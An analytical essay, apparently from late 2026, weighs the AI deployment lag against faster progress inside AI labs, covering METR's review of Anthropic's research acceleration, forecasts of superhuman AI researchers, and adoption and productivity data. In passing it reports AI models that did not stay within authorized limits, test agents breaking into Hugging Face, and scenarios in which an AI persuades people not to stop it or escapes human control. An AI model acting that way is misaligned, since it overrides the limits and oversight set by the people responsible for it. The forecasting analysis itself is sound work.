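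In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places but says that such delays "merely buy us time". If established firms are slow, he expects startups to help them adopt AI or else to take their customers. If startups took the customers, nobody would need to reorganize the old firms. New firms that began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year would pass half of it in less than six years. Doubling would be hardest near the end, because the remaining customers would have the most reason to stay. Still, many office businesses have plenty of competitors that could put them under this kind of pressure, while AT&T had few.

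Amodei also told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than startups do, even though a developer can start using it almost at once. Large companies are slower because their lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool and their leaders have to explain the expense to managers two levels down. This is useful evidence because the tool needs so little installation that nearly all of the delay comes from people making decisions.

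OpenAI puts more emphasis on the gap that already exists, which *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the "capability overhang". This is the difference between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually get from it. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* argues that access alone will not close the gap, because people also need the ability and the incentive to use AI in real work. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, also said the models can do far more than most people use them for.

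Both companies profit if customers believe them. OpenAI sells the help that would close the overhang, and it looks better if slow adoption is blamed on customers rather than on its product. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of such a gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI's product does not clearly fit what people want. Anthropic needs customers to adopt soon because it has committed to buying large amounts of computing power. Press figures for these commitments range from $417 billion (Yeni Şafak) to $518 billion over ten years (Observer). According to Observer, Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not customers use the capacity.

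Amodei's refusal to buy for the fastest growth is better evidence of what he believes than his forecasts are, because he would lose the company if he got it wrong. It suggests that he expects a gap but doesn't know whether it will last one year or several. It doesn't show that a gap of decades is unlikely, since he might be wrong.

### Whether the AI would be good enough

The argument that AI will install itself depends on AI being good at the work involved, including redesigning organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this redesign is among the hardest parts of adoption, so the argument will not persuade them. Alexander's definition partly avoids this problem. If AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it can probably do most jobs in IT, training and compliance, so anyone who accepts his starting point also has to accept that AI could do much of the work of installing itself.

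AI that can do most of the jobs in an installation may still be unable to do all of them. Suppose an installation needs five different jobs, and there is a 90% chance that AI can do each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that AI can do all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, customers would still have to wait for a human specialist, though for less time than now, because the specialists would have less to do at each firm.

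OpenAI's hiring shows that today's models cannot install themselves in a large company without help. Amodei said in February that models' unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was one obstacle to deployment, although scores on OSWorld, which tests this skill, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in about 15 months. Neither fact refutes Alexander, because the gap he describes has not started yet. A better test would be the number of months of engineers' time each new customer needs, which should fall from year to year if AI is learning to install itself, even while the total number of engineers grows with demand.

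A commenter on *The real AI deploys itself* objected that weaker systems, excellent at some tasks and poor at others, will come before any that can do everything the essay imagines, and that society will have adapted to them first. This weakens the idea of a sudden takeover, but it could make Alexander's gap shorter, because much of the deployment would happen before the gap began. If weaker systems already did 30% of knowledge-work jobs on the day the gap began, AI would need to take over only another 20% to end it.

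### When a regulator says no

A regulator can refuse a system that works. *The real AI deploys itself* concedes that distrust and regulation could slow adoption, but expects AI to overcome them by quickly changing public attitudes and by lobbying. This is the weakest part of the essay, because professional bodies and unions could use the same AI to argue the other side, and a government that noticed machines lobbying for their own approval might well become stricter.

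Some developers are asking for regulation. Later in 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory technical testing for the most advanced models, like the testing airplanes undergo. Such a rule would apply to the model itself, so it could delay every use at once, including office work that needs no license today.

Alexander replies that some jobs will need no government approval, and that success in them will produce enough evidence of safety to win over the regulators of other jobs. How well this works depends on how similar the jobs are. Ten million correct invoices are very little evidence of whether AI can recognize sepsis. But doctors could use AI for a second opinion while still making every decision themselves, and hospitals could record how often the AI was wrong. Testing for an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases, which 300 hospitals with 1,000 cases a year each would collect in about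 five weeks. Regulators would then have direct evidence about the use they were being asked to approve, though a professional body that feared for its members' jobs might not care how good the evidence was.

Alexander's endpoint also allows for many refusals, because AI has to do only half of knowledge-work jobs. If the law closed 30% of those jobs to AI, it could still reach half of the total by taking over about 71% of the rest. Licensing alone could delay the end of his gap only if it covered more than half of all knowledge work. The gap could close in five years even if doctors and judges kept their jobs for another thirty years.

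## The case that the earlier date matters most

A company that builds an AI system can use it for AI research the same day, without a license, a sales team or outside customers. If that research quickly produces much stronger systems, the largest effects of advanced AI could begin inside a few companies while law firms and hospitals are still trying out an earlier generation. A forecast that widespread deployment will come late might then be correct and still lead readers to expect those effects too late.

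### One customer is enough

AI researchers write code, run experiments on computers and decide what to try next. Nearly all of this work is done at a screen, and the developer already has the AI system, the records it needs and the chips to run it. The people who built the system would also be the ones to approve its use. Most of the delays that hold up an insurer or a hospital, such as licensing and old contracts, are therefore short or absent, and the deployment lag in AI research could be a matter of weeks.

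AI that speeds up AI research brings forward the next model, which can speed up research further. People in the field call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated AI research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate.

The loop doesn't have to accelerate, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Call one year of progress at the old pace a step. Suppose that each step makes research *a* times as fast, but that the next step takes *b* times as much research. If the first step takes 12 months, step *n* takes

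12 × (b/a)^(n−1) months

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, the first four steps take 12, 9, about 7 and about 5 months, and later ones are quicker. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, they take 12, 16, about 21 and about 28 months, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time. Nobody can settle by argument alone which number is larger, and the answer could change if a company runs short of chips or data.

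Scott Alexander's estimates on Astral Codex Ten show how far AI might advance while ordinary firms are still adopting it. His diffusion gap and his *superhuman gap* both start with AGI. The superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may lead in each field. He gives similar estimates for two later events.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
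|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The median superhuman gap is six years shorter than the median diffusion gap. Fitting a smooth (lognormal) curve to each set of figures, and assuming the two gaps are independent, puts superhuman AI first in roughly 65% of cases. Alexander's main argument is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

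### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for itself, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. It plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check, as Rodriguez recounts. METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

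The visit ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

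The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's findings on his blog thezvi, reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it used to gain 10 points a year, it now gains 19. This describes the rate of improvement and doesn't mean the models are twice as capable.

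Based on the index and its other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The index alone would support a wider range. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

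The philosopher Toby Ord gets 1.4 by a different method. Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and he argues that the underlying trend is slower after adjusting for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. This may well be true, but outsiders then cannot check the best evidence against Ord's objection.

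How much of the acceleration comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could not explain why the speed-up has lasted. The timing also fits AI being a cause, because progress accelerated around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But other things changed at about the same time. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a broader acceleration, on three of its four measures, to reasoning models.

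Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Both figures can still be right. If half of research time is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments, making the staff 12 times as fast makes research only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8 times as fast.

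Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a road map and make the dangers worse. The concern is reasonable, but he also calls the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR's study is better evidence than a company's own claim, but much weaker than a result that other researchers can reproduce.

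A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold.

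### Forecasts that followed

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, including the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It now thinks SAR is likely to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

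TED-AI is a feasibility milestone, so it could arrive in December 2027, as forecast, before any accounting firm has bought it. That forecast still conflicts sharply with that of the LEAP experts, whose median date for a less demanding system was 2050, even assuming that it arrives this century. The two groups therefore disagree about when the technology will be possible, regardless of how fast firms adopt it.

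Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 estimate gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If experiments again take up half of research time, AI would have to make the other half nearly six times as fast for progress overall to be 1.7 times as fast.

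They then used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in *research taste*, the ability to choose good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
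| Extend the growing gain in software research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's simulation and keep only the cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's account of its own work, and an error in either would move several dates at once. The simulation is also questionable because even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the few cases that matched and took the next date from them, but a model that predicted the speed-up so poorly may also be wrong about what follows. They say they wrote the post quickly and reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

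If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3. That is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI risk researcher, had expected for the year, and it would give forecasters much less reason to change their dates than a larger speed-up would.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. On thezvi he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time, or if it fails when the crucial events come later than 2027.

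He also points out that people use "timelines" to mean the time until several different things:

- a system with some particular ability exists
- AI has some effect in the physical world
- AI has taken over AI research, with people functionally out of the loop
- human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the "point of no return")
- AI has visibly taken control
- everyone is dead

The list does not include widespread deployment. The first and third events could happen entirely inside one company. The others require AI to affect the world outside that company, but not necessarily through sales to ordinary firms.

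### Systems that exist before the public can use them

A developer decides who may use a finished model, and when. The three unreleased models in METR's data finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. The first was still unreleased in November, at least three months after its training ended. The acceleration looks smaller without such models. Anthropic's safety report on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

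Developers can also release a model without all its abilities. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began rolling out a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. September 2026 is therefore a fair release date for most of Astra's abilities, but its most advanced hacking skills have no public release date yet.

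Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI may since have developed a later model. A post titled *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist describes "Astra 6.2", which OpenAI has reportedly rated "High" for its ability to improve AI. A personal blog is weak evidence, and a risk rating doesn't show who can use a model.

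A company that withholds a model from customers may still use it for its own research. If it does so for a year, every other firm's deployment lag grows by a year, while the developer gets a year of faster research. A long lag in the wider economy could therefore coincide with rapid progress inside the laboratories, and would be partly caused by developers keeping their best systems to themselves.

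### Chips, experiments and the physical world

Research needs computing power as well as researchers. Alexander says he doesn't know what happens to progress when a company has far more AI talent than computing power to test its ideas. He writes that the loop could "fizzle out completely" for lack of chips or become extremely fast. He expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

METR looked for limits in computing power, data and new methods, and saw no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the details. Twelve months from METR's visit would cover most of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects SAR, but not the later rounds of self-improvement in which a chip shortage would matter more.

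The need for human work also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than five times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The researchers did tell METR of "signs of life" that AI might soon do some of these parts alone. But the speed-up so far doesn't show that the loop can run without people, which the most dramatic forecasts require. Higher scores on well-specified tests also don't guarantee equal gains in ordinary research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside OpenAI and Google lags far behind what such tests suggest.

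A different objection accepts that superhuman AI may arrive soon but doubts that it could change much from inside a data center, because new drugs need trials and new machines need factories. Alexander takes this seriously. He argues that inventors usually need many people working with one generation of technology before they learn enough to create the next. If that takes more than a year, no amount of intelligence can produce a century of progress in a year. He also thinks people probably wouldn't lose the ability to stop a hostile AI until superhuman AI had spread widely or an even stronger system had spread to some unknown degree. His median estimate for both the century of progress in a year and this loss of control is ten years after AGI, the same as for his diffusion gap. Slow deployment might therefore delay these effects.

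Some serious harms need only a network connection. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation METR published in August. No customer had to adopt anything first. Alexander adds that even before it had spread widely, an AI that was extremely good at persuasion might convince people not to stop it, and a foreign state could steal a model that its developer had never released. The case for watching the earlier date is therefore strong for cyberattacks, theft and loss of control inside a laboratory, but much weaker for anything that depends on new factories or on millions of workers changing how they work.

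### People who still need the later date

An accountant who is 55 and hopes to work until 65 needs to know whether firms like hers will hand over most of their accounts to AI by 2036. If SAR arrived in 2027, adoption might speed up, but she still wouldn't know when her employer will stop needing her. A programmer at an AI company may see his job change long before anyone else's, because his employer is the first to use the AI it develops.

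Schools plan over longer periods. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039, and the skills employers pay for then will depend on what AI they have adopted. A school that dropped bookkeeping as soon as a machine could do it might leave its students unprepared for jobs that still existed. Schools also have to decide when to use AI in their own classrooms, which is itself a deployment decision.

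A tax authority should base its forecast of income and payroll taxes on the share of work that AI actually does, because those taxes follow wages. Suppose workers earn $1 trillion a year and the government takes 30% of it. If AI can do all of their work but employers have not adopted it, the government still collects $300 billion. If employers use AI for a tenth of the paid work and the people who did it find no other work, the government loses $30 billion a year. Revenue from taxes on shares may change sooner, because investors buy and sell on what they expect.

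## What adoption so far shows about the length of the gap

AI does only a small share of the economy's work without a person in charge. People who expect a long deployment lag take this as a sign that firms are slow to use technology that is already available. Those who expect a short lag reply that the technology cannot yet do the work, so the lag has not begun. People also disagree about whether AI is spreading faster than computers did and whether firms that use it produce more.

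### Slow firms or weak systems

Suppose an insurer has used AI for a year, and the system settles 5% of claims while staff settle the rest. That adoption figure alone doesn't show how many claims the system could settle. If it could settle 60 of every 100 correctly and more cheaply than people, the feasibility date for those 60 has passed and the deployment lag is under way. If it could settle only six, the insurer already uses it for nearly every claim it can handle, and the feasibility date for the other 94 lies ahead.

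*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces an essay in which Patel argues that talk of slow diffusion is an excuse for weak systems. He says people make about a hundred judgments a day that depend on what they have learned on the job, and these judgments change from day to day, so a developer can't automate a whole job by training a model in a fixed set of skills beforehand. Models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job, and *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reports that he expects this to be a huge bottleneck. He still expects AGI within a decade or two.

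We can test Patel's explanation where friction is lowest, inside the AI companies. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, the company's own code and every reason to use both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company measures the results. An AI classifier reads the researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In a November update under the same title, OpenAI gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

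| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March may also come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

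Procurement rules and reluctant managers can explain few of these failures, so most of them probably reflect missing ability. Yet the same researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher's use of agents in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

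Heavy use of agents that often fail makes sense when checking is cheap. Suppose a task costs $60 of a person's time, an agent's attempt costs $5 and checking the result costs $10. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. With a chance of success *p*, delegating costs on average

5 + 10 + (1 − p) × 60

dollars, which is less than $60 whenever *p* is above 25%. If checking costs $40 instead, *p* has to exceed 75%. The date when AI becomes worth using for a task therefore depends on how easily somebody can tell good work from bad, as well as on how often the work is good. An agent that fixes a program can run the program to see whether it works. An agent that drafts a legal opinion leaves a lawyer to read all of it.

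### Benchmark hours and office hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the best-known measurements greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared the figures from OpenAI, and a similar set from Google, with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, he estimates that the horizon on real internal work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

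One of the benchmark's main authors had already warned in a January post for METR (2026) that a 50% horizon of some number of hours "does not mean we can delegate tasks" shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also vary by field, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model, METR treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds because agents rarely do as well in real use.

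Part of the discrepancy comes from whose working time each side counts. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour task would take two hours for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. A colleague who knows the code might finish it up to ten times faster, by Naam's estimate. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such a colleague, adjusting for this could reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to as little as three and four.

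The size of the gap also depends on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% success is probably around two hours, far longer than the 16 minutes at 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's benchmark, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That is about six times the horizon of OpenAI's agents, though a newer model would widen the gap. As real tasks get longer, success rates evidently fall quickly below 80% and then level off. This suggests that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a fact that only the team knows.

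A 33-fold gap would matter less if both horizons grew at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly, so the gap keeps widening. He bases this on the 80% success level at OpenAI between June and October. OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At that level of success, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is still fairly fast, though slower than the benchmark trend.

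The AI Futures Project could also reply that its forecast for 2027 doesn't depend mainly on agents finishing long tasks alone. Eli Lifland, quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for moving his median date, which had been about 2030. The older version of the group's model did rely on time horizons, and METR's January post shows how fragile that was. Changing one parameter, for how quickly successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data for choosing its value.

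METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states its main conclusion in its title. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task a computer can mark automatically, so progress on those tasks may not carry over to others.

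Outside software, the missing abilities are more ordinary. ShellBench, a test built by several organizations, including Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, gives agents multi-step personal errands in a mock-up of a person's email, calendar, receipts and chats. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical attempts on less than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments in 40.3% of cases. Few firms would let such a system handle their accounts, and their caution is better explained by the missing abilities than by slow diffusion.

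The same test shows how hard it can be to separate ability from friction. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. The environment determines what the model can see and which tools it can use, and a firm has to set it up. When a firm's AI fails, the model may be weak, or the firm may have connected a good model badly. OpenAI's 2025 test of professional tasks raises the same difficulty. Experts wrote realistic assignments that would take four to seven hours, and One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that human experts beat the AI only narrowly. But the assignments came with clear briefs, which real work often lacks.

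For long and loosely defined work, the evidence mostly suggests that AI still lacks the ability, so the feasibility date has not passed. For narrower work, such as monitoring a training run, that date may have passed. It would be evidence of a long lag if a system did a firm's own work reliably and for less than its staff, including the cost of checking, and still went unused for years. If firms usually adopted such systems within months, that would suggest a short lag. If a firm rejects a system because it fails at the work, that is not evidence for either.

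### Whether AI is spreading faster

Measured by number of users, AI has spread very fast. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) used national surveys of Americans to compare the adoption of generative AI, the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each. Overall, people took up generative AI faster than either of the other two, though at work they took it up only about as fast as the PC.

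The difference matters for Scott Alexander's estimate of the diffusion gap, which starts from the PC's 20 years and halves it because AI seems to be spreading faster. The workplace figures alone would not have justified halving it. But those figures are from 2024, before agents could do much, and use may have sped up since.

Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than buying a PC was. It costs nothing, needs no new equipment and commits nobody to changing how they work. The surveys show how quickly the numbers shrink as the standard rises:

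| United States, late 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | Nearly 40% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 23% |
| Workers who used it every workday | 9% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 1% to 5% |

None of these rows counts work that people have handed over.

Figures for firms have the same weakness. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from the same question, so new wording did not cause the rise. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. Adoption of new technologies more often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest in the middle. In its standard form, the odds that a firm uses AI grow at a constant percentage rate. Those odds rose 28% in eight months, from 18:82 to 22:78. At that pace, half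 of firms would use AI by late 2029.

Neither date marks widespread deployment. A firm counts as a user whether AI writes one advertisement a month or answers every customer, and a shop with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. Eight months is also a short period for projecting several years ahead, and an error of one point in either figure would change the result considerably.

Programming offers a better view of the work AI actually does, because that work leaves a record. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and ran it on developers' public code. This avoids relying on people to report their own AI use, which they forget or exaggerate. But the classifier detects only whether AI wrote the code, and a programmer may have planned, corrected and tested it. At OpenAI, more than half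 of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention.

Rapid growth in the number of people who try AI, or even use it daily, is weak evidence for a short lag. Stronger evidence would be a rapid rise in the share of some kind of work that AI completes with no person involved, soon after it became able to do so. If most workers used AI every day for ten years but still did themselves all the parts of their jobs that AI could reliably do, that would be evidence for a long lag.

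### More code, somewhat more software

Software is also the best place to see whether using AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. The study counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before *merging* (adding) them into the product.

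Pull requests per person rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The total rose more, to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, presumably because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests.

The company coped by skipping human review for many changes. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If there were 100 pull requests a week at the start, 11 went without human review. At 310 a week, about 99 did, nine times as many.

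Merge rates offer some reassurance about quality. Pull requests written by AI merged as often as the others, although they changed a median of 66 lines against 41. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. A merge shows that the company accepted a change, but not that anybody needed it, and late in the study the company was approving some changes automatically. The study also covers only one firm and doesn't compare it with a similar firm that had no mandate, and developers told to produce more will tend to produce more of whatever their managers count.

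A much larger study gets closer to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. They used a *matched event study*, which pairs each developer who starts using a tool with a similar one who has not, then compares how the output of each changes. They measured *commits*, the saved changes that make up a programmer's daily work, for three generations of tools:

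| Tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Plus agents that work on their own | 180% |

The gains were smaller at the stages closer to the customer. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of projects rose by 50%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews did not rise in proportion to releases.

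They explain the pattern by weak links. Coding is one stage of production, and people still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. How much one input can make up for a shortage of another is the *elasticity of substitution*, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version of such a model, if C is the amount of coding and H the amount of human work at the other stages, both set to 1 at the start,

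releases = (0.57 × C⁻³ + 0.43 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, and the weights are those that reproduce the main result. When coding rises by 180% (C = 2.8) and H stays at 1, releases rise by 30%. Infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 33%. On these assumptions, faster coding has already produced almost all the gain it can, and further gains have to come from the rest of the process.

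The estimates are uncertain, partly because developers may start using an agent just as a busy project begins, and matching on past behavior cannot fully correct for this. Releases may also lag behind commits, so some of the resulting software may not have been released yet. Flat total app use is the weakest evidence that the new software is worthless, because people have limited time for apps and a better app mostly takes users from a worse one.

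Outside software, most of the evidence is what managers report. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

This is consistent with a long lag, but it is weak evidence for one. The answer to a yes-or-no question about profit stays the same when a company's gain grows from 1% to 10%. Managers also rarely know what profit would have been without AI. And when an industry adopts AI, competition can force it to cut prices, so that customers get the benefit and the industry earns no more than before.

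Profits can also fall at first, even when the investment is a good one. The Diff argues that growth depends on how willing people, institutions and investors are to bear the temporary cost of rebuilding firms around new technology. If a company spends $10 million on reorganization in one year and saves $4 million in each year after it, it needs two and a half years of savings to recover the cost. A survey of such companies during that period would show many adopters and few gains, as it would if the technology were useless. Only a later survey of the same companies could distinguish the two cases.

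If output kept lagging far behind AI use at the same firms year after year, that would suggest a long lag. A short lag would be more likely if releases, sales and profits caught up within two or three years, especially if the firms that reorganized most had gained most.

### What today's systems cannot show

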